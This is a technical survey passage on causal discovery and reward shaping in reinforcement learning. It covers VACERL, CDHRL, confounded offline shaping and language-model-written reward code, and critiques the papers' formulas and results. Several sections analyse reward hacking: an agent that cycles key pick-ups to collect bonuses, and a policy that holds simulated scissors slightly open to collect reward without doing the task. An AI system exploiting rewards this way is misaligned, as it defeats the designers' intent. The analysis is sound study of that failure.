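VACERL, a method by Nguyen and colleagues, uses steps as the nodes of its causal graph and doesn't need a list of variables. Each step pairs an observation with an action, such as seeing the key and picking it up. A person supplies the goal and its reward. A random policy explores first, and the method stores only the episodes that reach the goal.

In the first phase, a Transformer, a network that assigns attention weights to the parts of its input, learns to predict the last step of each stored episode from the earlier ones. VACERL ranks the steps by attention, merges those with the same action and nearly the same observation, and keeps the top M as "crucial" steps. With four successful episodes of the two-room task, the attention covered every action in one corner of the map. With 40, it focused on taking the key and opening the door. The best M for this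 task was 70, and performance changed a lot with M because a small set misses causes and a large one adds redundant nodes to the graph.

The second phase looks for arrows between the crucial steps. Each possible arrow from step j to step i has a strength η_ij, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a probability. The method alternates between two kinds of update. With the strengths fixed, it draws graphs at random and trains networks to predict each crucial step from the earlier steps that are its parents in the drawn graph. It then fixes the networks and adjusts the strengths. At the end, it keeps an arrow from j to i if

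η_ij > η_ji and σ(η_ij) > 0.7

The first condition chooses a direction and the second removes weak arrows. (Some tasks used a threshold of 0.6.)

The printed rule for adjusting the arrow strengths looks wrong. It changes η_ij by −β(σ(η_ij) − e)L, where β is the step size, e is 1 if the drawn graph contains the arrow and 0 otherwise, and L is the prediction error. Averaged over many drawn graphs, this weakens exactly the arrows that reduce the error. The sign would be right if L were a likelihood, which is higher for better predictions. The printed pseudocode has a different problem. It updates only arrows in the drawn graph and can only strengthen them, so an arrow could become strong merely because one step often precedes another in successful episodes. These may be misprints, since the graph VACERL learned for the two-room task is mostly sensible. It has arrows from picking up the key to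 opening the door and from opening the door to picking up the box. It also has an unexpected arrow from dropping the ball to picking up the box, which Nguyen and colleagues defend on the grounds that the agent can hold only one object at a time.

Storing only successes limits what any algorithm could learn from the data. In the gripper example, the hand vibrates in 74 per cent of successful attempts, but without records of failed attempts, there is no way to tell whether it vibrates just as often in those.

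### From the graph to a bonus

The third phase turns the graph into a tree. The goal-reaching step is the root, its parents come next, then their parents, and so on. To avoid cycles, VACERL drops any arrow whose cause has a lower attention score than its effect, so the attention scores still influence the causal order. A step at depth d in a tree of height h has the value

r_causal = r_g − (d − 1)r₀, with r₀ = αr_g/h

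where r_g is the reward for reaching the goal and α is a constant that a person sets. The agent receives r_causal/√n on top of the task reward, where n counts how often it has taken that step.

The design is meant to give larger bonuses to steps nearer the goal. But the listed value of α is 0.001, so when the goal reward is 1, r_causal is between 0.999 and 1 for every step in the tree. The first visit to any crucial step then earns about as much as reaching the goal, whatever the step's depth. The program may instead multiply the whole bonus by α, as Nguyen and colleagues do for the count-based and attention-based bonuses they use for comparison, and then no bonus would exceed 0.001.

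### Results and the start-up problem

The experiments covered ten navigation tasks with three training runs each. VACERL had the best average return on seven of them, counting one tie. Four of the tasks show the range:

| Task | Training steps | PPO | Count-based bonus | Attention bonus | VACERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 35,000 | 0.66 ± 0.58 | 0 | 0.59 ± 0.53 | 0.96 ± 0.04 |
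| Two small rooms | 2 million | 0.09 ± 0.13 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.48 ± 0.43 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Two larger rooms with distracting objects | 30 million | 0 | 0.69 ± 0.25 | 0.26 ± 0.46 | 0.77 ± 0.03 |
| Three small rooms | 50 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 ± 0.50 |

On the two-room tasks, simple counting did about as well as the causal graph. Only VACERL made any progress with three rooms, but its average of 0.29 with a spread of 0.50 matches one run at about 0.87 and two at zero.

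VACERL's clearest advantage was in the noisy-TV test, where Nguyen and colleagues gave the agent an extra action that replaced its observation with random noise. In their learning curves, VACERL still solved the two-room task, while agents with count-based bonuses or random network distillation got stuck watching the noise. VACERL gives no bonus for watching noise because it doesn't help to predict the last step of a successful episode. However, as in GRD's noise test on Ant, the noise was unrelated to success rather than spuriously correlated with it.

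In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues removed the graph and gave the agent bonuses proportional to the attention scores. This worked much less well, which they take as evidence that causation is a better guide than correlation. However, they multiplied the attention scores by 0.001. If the graph-based bonuses were close to 1, as the printed formula implies, they were at least roughly a thousand times larger than the attention-based ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the graph from that of bonus size.

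VACERL can't find a graph until the agent has succeeded at least once. The agent explored randomly for the first 300,000 steps in tasks with two small rooms and for the first million in tasks with three. In tasks with a simulated robot arm, where the graph's nodes served as subgoals instead of earning bonuses, random exploration succeeded too rarely, so an existing hierarchical learner had to collect the first successes. If no available policy ever reaches the goal, the method has no data from which to build a graph, even though such tasks most need a bonus.

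### Subgoals from a graph of variables

*Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the start-up problem by working outwards from the agent's actions instead of backwards from the goal. But its method, CDHRL, needs a list of variables. In 2D-Minecraft, a simplified version of the game, these include the numbers of sticks, stone pickaxes and pieces of iron ore the agent has.

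At first the agent controls only its own actions. It varies them, learns which variables respond, and trains a policy for each new subgoal of the form "increase X" or "decrease X". The policy receives a reward of 1 whenever X moves in the required direction. If the policy succeeds often enough, the agent can use it to change X deliberately and see which other variables respond. For instance, once the agent can make stone pickaxes, it can discover that owning them affects its chance of obtaining iron ore. CDHRL learns the arrows by the same kind of alternating optimisation as VACERL, but it uses a likelihood instead of the error, and its data come from these approximate interventions.

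When the search finds no new arrows, an upper controller learns from the task reward alone which subgoals to pursue. In 2D-Minecraft, only a diamond earns a reward. Peng and colleagues gave several other hierarchical learners the same kind of subgoals, and a person removed the useless ones from one learner's list. That learner and two others had success rates near zero for the first million steps. CDHRL learned faster than all the other learners, even counting its pre-training time. Its graph was also more accurate than one learned from random actions. The method works only with discrete variables.

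### Measured influence

An arrow in a graph of the whole environment doesn't show when the influence is active. A robot arm can move an object, but only while it is close enough to touch it. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask whether the arrow from the action to the object is active in the current state s. They measure this by the conditional mutual information

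C(s) = I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s)

which is the amount by which knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the next position S′ⱼ of object j. Suppose the gripper chooses at random between a firm and a loose grip, and the object lifts with probability 0.9 or 0.1. Then C is 0.53 bits. If the hand is too far away to affect the object, C is zero. To estimate C, a network predicts the object's next position for each of 64 random actions, and the method compares each prediction with the average of them all.

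Seitzer and colleagues assume the overall graph and discover only which influences are active. A person divides the state into objects and chooses which one matters. If that person chose the hand's vibration, shaking the hand would earn a bonus.

The agent trains on the task reward plus λC(s), and a person must also choose the weight λ. In a simulated pick-and-place task, an agent with a suitable λ reached a success rate of 60 per cent four times faster than one without the bonus. In a run with no task reward, the agent learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. Seitzer and colleagues regard this as good preparation for later tasks. The behaviour also shows that the bonus rewards control over the object, regardless of where the object should go.

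Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, look for important places instead of important objects. Their "causal capacity" is the entropy of the next state under a random policy. It is high at a crossroads, where different actions lead to different places, and low in a corridor. It is also easier to estimate than C, because it requires only records of random movement and no prediction for each action. But this entropy has two parts:

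H(S′ | s) = I(S′; A | s) + H(S′ | A, s)

The first part is the agent's influence, and the second is the randomness that remains once the action is known. A spot where gusts threw a robot about would have a high causal capacity even if the robot's actions changed nothing. In a maze with reliable movement, the second part is small and the measure is roughly a count of the exits.

The method uses the states with the highest capacity, mostly junctions and doorways, as subgoals and rewards progress towards the next one. Yu and colleagues tested it on navigation in two mazes and two simulated houses. Combined with the learning algorithm TD3, it had a success rate at least 25 per cent higher on average than the other algorithms. The method finds places where choices matter, but it does not discover a graph of the environment's variables.

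### Empowerment on a learned causal model

Empowerment is the largest influence an agent could have on its next state, again measured as mutual information. *Towards Empowerment Gain Through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECL, a method that learns a causal model from data and computes empowerment on it. As in GRD, masks record which state and action variables affect each variable of the next state. ECL finds these masks with independence tests or a sparsity penalty.

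A separate exploration policy is supposed to seek states where the masked model gives the agent more empowerment than a full model with every arrow. In practice, it maximises only the difference between the two models' predictions. The data it collects then help to correct the masks. Empowerment thus guides the collection of data, and the policy for the actual task trains on a different bonus:

r = r_task + λ[KL(env ‖ masked) − KL(env ‖ full)]

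Each KL term measures how far a model's predictions are from what the environment does. The bonus is positive where the full model predicts better than the masked one, which usually means the graph is missing something. Cao and colleagues add the bonus so that the policy doesn't rely too heavily on the learned graph.

The F1 score measures the accuracy of the graph and is 1 when a method finds every true arrow and no false ones. On the densest graph in a simulated colour-matching environment, ECL scored 0.97 with independence tests and 0.93 with the sparsity penalty. Earlier methods using the same discovery techniques scored 0.94 and 0.85, respectively. The version of ECL with independence tests also earned the highest task rewards in all three main environments, with four random seeds.

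### A key that the agent can pick up again

An agent may earn more by collecting bonuses than by finishing its task. Suppose picking up the key earns 0.1, the box earns 1 and γ is 0.99. The agent can drop the key and pick it up again, which earns the bonus every second step. In an endless episode, this is worth

0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.0

so the best policy never opens the door. Each round of dropping and picking up delays the box by two steps, which costs about 2 per cent of its value. Any repeatable bonus above roughly 0.02 therefore makes another round worthwhile.

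This could happen in VACERL's two-room task. The agent can drop objects there, and it has to drop the key to free a hand for the box. The learned graph therefore has one node for picking up the key and another for dropping it, so both steps of the cycle would earn a bonus.

The value of cycling depends on the rule for paying the bonus:

| Rule | Value of cycling forever |
|---|---|
| 0.1 for every pick-up | 5.0 |
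| 0.1/√n for the n-th pick-up, starting from the first | 1.1 |
| 0.1/√n for the n-th pick-up, after 100 earlier ones | 0.4 |
| 0.1 for the first pick-up in each episode | 0.1 |
| Potential-based, with Φ = 0.1/γ when holding the key and 0 otherwise | 0 |

VACERL uses the decaying rule. If the count runs through the whole of training, a bonus that starts at 0.1 falls below 0.02 after about 25 pick-ups. A bonus that starts near 1, as in the printed formula, takes about 2,500 pick-ups, which is still few in 2 million steps. The distortion therefore fades as training goes on. If the count restarted with every episode, the incentive would return each time. An agent that Nguyen and colleagues trained without the decay did worse on the two-room task than the full method but better than plain PPO. With permanent bonuses near 1, cycling would have been worth far more than the box, so either the actual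 bonuses were much smaller or the agent never found the loop.

CDHRL prevents the problem at the top level because the upper controller earns nothing for reaching a subgoal. The subgoals still have a smaller loophole. "Increase the number of keys" counts as achieved whenever the number rises, so an agent that already has a key could achieve this by dropping the key and picking it up again.

The only safeguard on the influence bonus of Seitzer and colleagues is a sensible λ, since the bonus doesn't decay and isn't potential-based. The agent wouldn't even need to drop the key to keep earning it, because it gets the bonus at every step in which it could move the key. At γ = 0.99, a constant 0.01 per step adds up to a discounted total of 1 in an endless episode, the same as the reward for the box. The conflict between the bonus and the task reward is mild in pick-and-place, where the arm can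 earn both by holding the object at a target in the air. It would be more serious in a task that ends on success or requires the agent to let go.

Yu and colleagues use a potential-based reward for subgoals, which should leave the optimal policies unchanged. They describe it as a reward for progress and an equal penalty for going back. The theorem behind this guarantee also requires a factor of γ, but omitting it matters little here, since cycling with a bonus and penalty of 0.1 would gain an agent only 0.05. A bigger concern is that they build a separate potential for the region around each subgoal and join them without proving that the result is a single function of the state. If the potential reset at a border between regions, an agent might gain reward by walking in circles through several of them.

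ECL's bonus disappears where the masked model predicts as well as the full one, so the agent earns nothing for picking up a key that the graph represents correctly. But the bonus has no fixed decay or potential-based form, and ECL settles the masks before it trains the task policy. If the masks lacked the arrow from the hand to the key, the masked model would mispredict every pick-up and the agent could earn the bonus repeatedly.

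None of these bonus formulas uses the remaining rule, which gives the bonus only once per episode. That rule would stop the cycling but could still change the optimal policy. If the door were already open, a bonus of 0.1 would justify a detour of up to ten steps to pick up a useless key. The rule also requires remembering whether the agent has already picked up the key, because the current state may not show it.

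### Causal diagrams that a person supplies

A reward machine provides this kind of memory. It is a finite-state machine that tracks which events have happened and gives rewards accordingly. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2024) combines reward machines with causal diagrams in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events that Paliwal and colleagues introduced in 2023. In the paper's example, an agent has to bring either coffee or soda to an office. Soda earns 1. Coffee earns 0.91 on average, because the coffee machine malfunctions one time in ten, which lowers the reward from 1 to 0.1. But the soda is behind a one-way door, and a flower pot that the agent must not knock over blocks the only way from there to the office. A person writes this down as a rule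 that after the soda, the agent won't reach the office before it reaches the flower pot. The method combines the rule with the reward machine, works out the best and worst future rewards that remain possible, and ends the episode when both are zero, which happens here as soon as the agent takes the soda. Corazza and colleagues prove that learning still converges to an optimal policy, provided that the diagram is true of the environment. The method doesn't discover the diagram or test it against data. If someone moved the flower pot and left the diagram unchanged, episodes would still end when the agent took the soda, so it would never find out that it could now deliver the soda.

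## Shaping rewards from data with hidden common causes

Corazza and colleagues rely on a person's causal diagram being right. Another approach also assumes a diagram instead of discovering one, but it includes a hidden confounder at every step and calculates bounds on what the confounder leaves undetermined. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) developed this approach for small grid worlds in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, and Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) extended it to simulated robots in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*.

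In this setting, the designer wants to turn a log of past behaviour into a shaping potential. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. Standard methods can estimate this value from a log if there are no hidden confounders, which GRD also assumes. The assumption fails when the demonstrator (the person or program whose behaviour is in the log) reacted to something the log omits.

### Why more data does not help

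Suppose a human operator controls the gripper, and half of the objects are sturdy and half fragile. The operator can see which is which, squeezes the sturdy ones hard and the fragile ones gently, and lifts every one. The log contains the force and the outcome but not the kind of object, and every hard squeeze in it succeeded.

An agent that can't tell the objects apart might conclude that it should always squeeze hard. This would succeed with the sturdy half, but nobody knows what would happen to the fragile half, because the operator never squeezed a fragile object hard. The agent's success rate would be 0.5 if all the fragile objects broke and 1 if they all survived. Both possibilities produce the same log, so more attempts by the same operator would not distinguish them. The log does show that the rate lies between 0.5 and 1, and the method of Li and colleagues uses bounds of this kind.

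Li and colleagues describe the general problem as a confounded Markov decision process. At each step, a hidden value u is drawn at random. The demonstrator sees both the state s and u, then chooses an action a. The reward and the next state depend on s, a and u, but the log contains only states, actions and rewards. The learning agent chooses its action from s alone, which amounts to a causal intervention that removes the arrow from u to the action. Because u influenced the demonstrator's choices, the rewards and next states recorded after an action can differ systematically from those the agent would get. The data therefore don't determine the reward function or the transition function. They assume that u is drawn anew at every step, which fits gusts of wind better than the fragility of an object that stays in the gripper for several steps.

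### The causal Bellman equation

The ordinary Bellman equation defines the optimal value of a state as the highest expected sum, over all actions, of the immediate reward and the value of the next state. To allow for the hidden confounder, Li and colleagues split this sum into two parts, following the economist Charles Manski's work on bounds. One part covers the cases in which the demonstrator took action a, and the log shows what happened. The other covers the cases in which the demonstrator chose something else, so the log can't show what a would have done. For these, the equation assumes the best:

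V̄ₕ(s) = maxₐ [ P(a | s) · (R̃(s, a) + E[V̄ₕ₊₁(s')]) + (1 − P(a | s)) · (b + max V̄ₕ₊₁) ]

Here P(a | s) is the share of visits to s in which the demonstrator took a, and R̃(s, a) is the average reward recorded afterwards. The expectation is over the recorded next states. The constant b is the known maximum reward for one step, and max V̄ₕ₊₁ is the highest bound of any state at the next step. The calculation starts at the end of the episode, where the value is zero, and works backwards. Li and colleagues prove that V̄ₕ(s) is never below the true optimal value for an agent that can't see u. If there are several logs, each gives a valid bound, so Li and colleagues take the lowest.

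A single step with rewards of at most 1 shows the arithmetic. Suppose the demonstrator took one action 30 per cent of the time with a mean reward of 0.9, and another 70 per cent of the time with a mean reward of 0.2. Their bounds are

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.97

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44

and the bound for the state is the higher one, 0.97. If rewards can't be negative, the same reasoning with 0 in place of 1 gives lower bounds of 0.27 and 0.14. The first action is therefore worth between 0.27 and 0.97 and the second between 0.14 and 0.44. The ranges overlap, so the data don't settle which action is better.

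Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that walks down a hallway, earning 1 for each move forward. A stable robot moves forward with a small step and becomes unstable with a big one. For an unstable robot, the hidden u determines which step size is right. The right one moves it forward and makes it stable, and the wrong one costs a point. One demonstrator sees u and always steps correctly when unstable, and the other always gets it wrong. The published values for the start of the hallway are:

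| | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value for a robot that can't see u | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Value estimated from the competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 |
| Value estimated from the incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 |
| Causal upper bound | 9.0 | 9.5 |

The competent demonstrator's data suggest that stability doesn't matter, because someone who sees u recovers at once. The causal bound restores the preference for stability.

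Some of these numbers look wrong. Under the printed rules, a stable robot can take ten small steps and earn 10, not 5.5, so an upper bound of 9.5 would be too low. Stability would still be better, since an unstable start has a value of 9. The incompetent demonstrator's figures don't illustrate confounding either. Once unstable, this demonstrator loses a point at every remaining step, and it couldn't do worse from the same moment if it were stable. The lower value for stability probably comes from averaging over different moments, since this demonstrator is stable only early on, when most of the penalties are still to come.

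### When the bounds are too loose

Shaping uses only differences in potential, so a bound that is high everywhere does not guide the agent. The equation tends to produce such bounds because it assigns high bounds to rare actions. An action that the demonstrator took 5 per cent of the time, with a mean reward of 0, still has a bound of 0.95.

This limits how much the bounds from one log can differ. Suppose there are k actions and the demonstrator tried all of them in every state. The rarest has a share of at most 1/k, so at least 1 − 1/k of its bound comes from the optimistic term, which is the same in every state. Let w be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and Dₕ the largest difference between the bounds of any two states at step h. Then

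Dₕ ≤ (w + Dₕ₊₁)/k

and working backwards, Dₕ never exceeds w/(k − 1). With four actions, two states' bounds can differ by at most a third of the reward range, even if their true values differ by a hundred times as much. Only states from which the episode might end early can differ by more.

The bounds for the walking robot show this flatness. The appendix lists them for every position, though it gives 7.6 and 9.3 at the start where the main text gives 9.0 and 9.5. Over the first nine positions, the bound for an unstable robot stays between 7.5 and 8.0, while the published optimal value falls from 5 to 1. The potential favors stability but contains almost no information about how far the robot has to go.

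The published algorithm avoids some of this looseness by skipping actions that the demonstrator never took in a state, although the equation would give those actions the highest bounds. If a demonstrator always took an action with a mean reward of 0.2 and never tried one with a mean of 0.9, the algorithm would set the state's upper bound to 0.2. Skipping can thus make the potential more informative, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

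Another way to get tighter bounds is to assume that the hidden confounder had only a limited influence on the demonstrator. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) takes this approach to estimating how well a given policy would do, and warns that without such a limit the bias can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. A person has to choose the limit and can't confirm it from the log. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) describes a way to test how much the choice matters by gradually increasing the assumed confounding and seeing how quickly the worst case deteriorates.

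### An unchanged optimum and a bad training run

Li and colleagues say that potential-based shaping never changes the optimal policies, but also that a biased potential can encourage "undesirable behaviors". Both can be true because the shaping theorem is about which policy is best in the shaped task, and an agent in training hasn't found that policy yet.

By Wiewiora's equivalence, the potential works like a set of initial value estimates. Suppose a northern route is worth 0.1 to an agent that can't see the wind, and a southern route is worth 0.5. A demonstrator who could see the wind did well in the north, so the values estimated from the log are 0.8 for the north and 0.5 for the south. If each trip moves the agent's estimate a tenth of the way to the true value, the agent goes north six times before its estimate for that route falls below 0.5. The southern route remains optimal throughout,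 but a real robot might not survive six trips through the north.

Underestimates can do more lasting damage than overestimates. If the potential is right for the north but is only 0.05 for the south, an agent that always takes the better-looking route will never go south and never discover the mistake. An agent that overestimates a route will try it and correct the estimate. Li and colleagues therefore require the potential to be at least as high as the optimal value. They also cap it at H, the number of steps in an episode, because rewards are at most 1. They call this condition "conservative optimism".

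They modify Q-UCB, a learning algorithm that gives bonuses to rarely tried actions, to start its estimates at zero and scale its bonuses by the highest potential. They then prove a bound on its regret, the total return lost during training compared with always acting optimally. For state-action pairs that the potential exposes as clearly bad, the bound grows with H⁵ instead of H⁶, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With 20 steps, that is a factor of 20. For all other pairs, the growth is the same as without shaping. Conservative optimism alone doesn't ensure an improvement, because a potential of H in every state satisfies it but exposes no bad pairs.

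Even with a perfect potential, how well shaping works depends on the agent's initial value estimates. When Φ is the true optimal value, the optimal action in each state has a shaped value of zero and all other actions have negative values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent whose estimates start at zero therefore can't tell an optimal action it has tried from actions it hasn't. If the estimates start slightly below zero, the optimal action stands out the first time the agent tries it.

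Optimism is less suitable for an agent that has to act on the log alone, with no chance to correct its mistakes. For that case, *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) replaces b with the lowest possible reward and the best next state with the worst, which gives a lower bound on the value. In one example, the video game Pong, the demonstrator sees the opponent and hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner that can't see the opponent overestimates how well centre shots work. Across twelve Atari games with similarly hidden information, the learner using the lower bound consistently beat the standard one.

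### Windy grid worlds

Li and colleagues tested their shaping method in four small grid worlds where wind can blow the agent off course. The agent loses 0.1 for each step, gains 0.2 for a coin and loses 1 for touching lava. The demonstrators could see the wind, but the agent couldn't. In two of the lava worlds, an adventurous demonstrator crossed a northern passage only when the air was still. A north wind blows there 70 or 80 per cent of the time, but the log doesn't record the wind, so the passage looks safe.

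The researchers compared the causal bound with potentials based on the demonstrators' average returns from each state, using the lowest, highest or mean value across the logs. They also tested BCQ, a neural-network method that learns from a fixed log. Three random seeds went into the regret curves, and a separate table gives the share of states in which each method learned an optimal action:

| Method | Empty world | Lava, easy | Lava, hard | Lava maze |
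|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-UCB without shaping | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| BCQ without shaping | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Shaping with the causal bound | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Shaping with the lowest value | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Shaping with the highest value | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Shaping with the mean value | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Shaping with BCQ | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

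Shaping with the causal bound gave the best results in all three lava worlds. Its lead was widest in the maze, where two of the three coins are traps for an agent that can't see the wind. In the empty world, ignoring the wind did little harm and BCQ did better. Unshaped Q-UCB scored near zero, but Li and colleagues explain that the algorithm is designed for rewards between 0 and 1 and starts with estimates far too high for these tasks, so its scores don't show that shaping was necessary.

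In every world except the maze, one of the three demonstrators acted at random. Random actions don't depend on the wind, so that demonstrator's log has no hidden confounding, and anyone who knew this could have estimated the rewards and transitions from it directly. No baseline does this. The maze result is therefore the best evidence for the method. However, the maze's three demonstrators all headed for particular places and may have left many actions untried, in which case the algorithm's skipping rule would have affected the potential.

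### Simulated robots with missing sensors

The equation needs changes for robots with continuous movements. Juliani and colleagues add a discount factor and prove that the discounted equation still gives an upper bound. Their program only approximates this equation. A continuous action has probability zero, so they use the density of a fitted bell curve, which can exceed 1. They replace the maximum over actions with an average over the demonstrators' actions, assuming the demonstrators were competent. They also look for the best state the robot could reach from its current state by a different action, instead of the best state anywhere. The last two changes lower the estimate, which makes it less flat, but it may no longer be an upper bound.

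They created 18 test settings from six simulated tasks by hiding one or more state variables from the agent. The logs came from demonstrators who had access to all of them. Soft actor-critic (SAC) without shaping was the baseline. Two rival methods took their potentials from CQL, which learns deliberately low value estimates from a log, and T-REX, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. A recurrent version of SAC used no log but could remember past observations. The scores below are the best averages reached during training, over five seeds (three for recurrent SAC):

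| Task and hidden variables | SAC | CQL shaping | T-REX shaping | Recurrent SAC | Causal shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 1,344 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Hopper, all angles | 304 | 557 | 310 | 460 | 305 |
| Hopper, turning motion of torso and joints | 372 | 422 | 367 | 3,468 | 1,442 |
| HalfCheetah, angle of the front tip | 2,013 | 2,039 | 2,059 | 7,957 | 2,055 |
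| Walker2D, forward velocity | 3,640 | 3,766 | 2,830 | 1,105 | 4,295 |
| Ant, one angular velocity of the torso | 3,750 | 3,190 | 3,662 | 1,225 | 2,963 |

Causal shaping had the highest score in 8 of the 18 settings and recurrent SAC in 5. Relative to plain SAC, causal shaping averaged 1.29, compared with 0.85 for CQL, 0.96 for T-REX and 1.93 for recurrent SAC. A few very large gains raise these averages. Without the Hopper setting in the third row, causal shaping's average is 1.14. The interquartile mean, which ignores the top and bottom quarters, is 1.09 for causal shaping and 0.88 for recurrent SAC. Causal shaping therefore improves on plain SAC modestly but fairly dependably, while recurrent SAC's memory helps greatly in some tasks and fails in others.

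The success of memory also shows that these settings differ from the model in the theorem, where the hidden variables are drawn anew at each step. A hidden joint angle depends on how the robot has moved, so an agent can partly infer it from earlier observations. Juliani and colleagues confirmed with independence tests that the hidden variables were related to both the demonstrators' actions and the next state, but those tests don't show that the variables are drawn anew each time.

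They used the same kind of test to choose which variables to hide, measuring how strongly each was related to the rest of the return once the other variables were known. They used the tests only to set up the experiments, and the shaping method still assumes its causal diagram. In Hopper, causal shaping helped more as this relation grew stronger, up to a point. When all the robot's angles were hidden, no method learned to hop properly.

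The guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policies may not hold in these experiments. As *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states, the γ in the shaping term has to be the agent's own discount factor. Juliani and colleagues' formula follows this rule, but their list of settings gives 1 for shaping and 0.99 for the agent. If they ran it that way, the bonus before scaling was

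Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s')

The bracket is proper potential-based shaping. The last term is an extra reward that the agent can collect at every step for being in a state with a high potential. The program caps the potential at 100 times the largest reward in the log, so this term can be as large as that reward. Juliani and colleagues multiply the whole bonus by a factor they tuned for each task, 0.1 for Hopper and 0.001 for Ant. In Hopper, the extra reward could therefore reach a tenth of the largest reward in the log at each step, enough to change which policy is optimal if two policies have similar returns.

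## Removing spurious terms from reward functions written by language models

Shaping speeds up learning for a reward function that already exists. In automated reward design, a language model writes the reward function itself. A person supplies a description of the task and a score F for finished behaviour, such as the success rate. The language model writes reward code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on it, and the policy's score shows how good the code was. The goal is the reward function that produces the best-scoring policy:

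R* = argmax F(policy trained on R)

LaRe, the redistribution method of Qu and colleagues, also uses code from a language model, but it fits the weights to returns. In the methods this section covers, the language model usually chooses the weights too, and testing each candidate reward function takes a full training run.

### Reward code by trial and error

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code without its reward function. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each and kept the reward function whose policy scored highest. It then returned that reward function to GPT-4, with a summary of how each term and the score had changed during training, and asked for 16 revised versions. Each search had five rounds, and each task got five searches. The reported score is the average over five new policies trained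 on the final reward function.

On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts in 83 per cent of cases. Removing the summary of individual terms lowered its normalised score on nine of the tasks by an average of 28.6 per cent. When Eureka started from human-written rewards, it improved on them whether they were good or bad. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at building a reward from them. If they are right, a causal graph that selects variables helps with the part of reward design that people already do better.

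Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, divide the work. Their method, URDP, lets the language model propose terms and leaves the weights to Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the scores so far to choose which weights to try next. Before any training, URDP also gives each term r an uncertainty:

U(r) = 1 − share of the sampled reward functions that contain r or a near copy

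URDP uses these values to discard redundant candidates and to decide how much tuning each remaining one gets. According to the text, uncertain candidates get more tuning runs, but the printed pseudocode divides the number of runs by the uncertainty, which would give them fewer. On 35 tasks, URDP found better rewards than earlier methods with less simulation. However, agreement between samples isn't evidence about causes. If the language model proposed the gripper's vibration in every sample, vibration would have an uncertainty of zero.

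Both methods depend on F to reveal a bad term. *RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies selected by success rate reach the final goal but often follow the task instructions poorly. It instead uses a vision-language model to revise the reward code based on the observed behaviour.

### A rising pot and a half-open pair of scissors

*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026; same first author as URDP) argues that trial and error wastes training runs on terms that sound relevant but don't cause success. It describes two failures from tasks with a pair of simulated hands. In a pot-lifting task, the language model writes a reward for the pot's lifting speed, and both reward and success stay near zero during training. In a task that requires opening a pair of scissors, the language model writes a reward for the scissors being open. The agent holds them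 slightly open and collects the reward without completing the task, which is reward hacking.

Yang and colleagues counted how often each failure occurred among the reward functions that the two earlier methods generated for 20 tasks:

| Method | Training never starts | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

The table has no row for CRWM, the paper's own method. The evidence that CRWM avoids the failures is a set of training curves from selected tasks, in which reward and success rise together. The percentages also cover generated reward functions in general, including the bad candidates that a search is meant to reject.

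Yang and colleagues treat both terms as spurious correlates, but neither resembles the gripper's vibration. A pot can't rise without upward speed. If downward motion counts as negative, speed multiplied by the length of a time step is the change in height, so rewarding speed is almost the same as potential-based shaping with height as the potential. The signal may still be too noisy to learn from, as they argue, but that is a training problem rather than a causal one.

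The scissors can't be fully open without first being slightly open, so a correct causal graph would connect the opening to success. The fault is in how the term rewards opening. If any opening earns the same reward at every step, the agent has no reason to open the scissors further, and a small penalty for effort would discourage it from doing so. Rewarding increases in the angle and penalising decreases would remove the problem while keeping the variable. Deleting the term because a graph shows no link between opening and success may also stop the hacking, but that graph would be wrong.

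### A first graph from varied reward weights

CRWM is meant to learn once which terms matter and then apply this to new tasks. It begins with reward functions that Eureka and URDP produce for a set of training tasks, each with three to eight terms. For each reward function, the researchers draw 30 sets of weights at random, train a policy with each set and record its score. They publish six rows as an example:

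| Weight on hold distance | Weight on grasp force | Weight on rotation | Weight on position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.207 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.331 |
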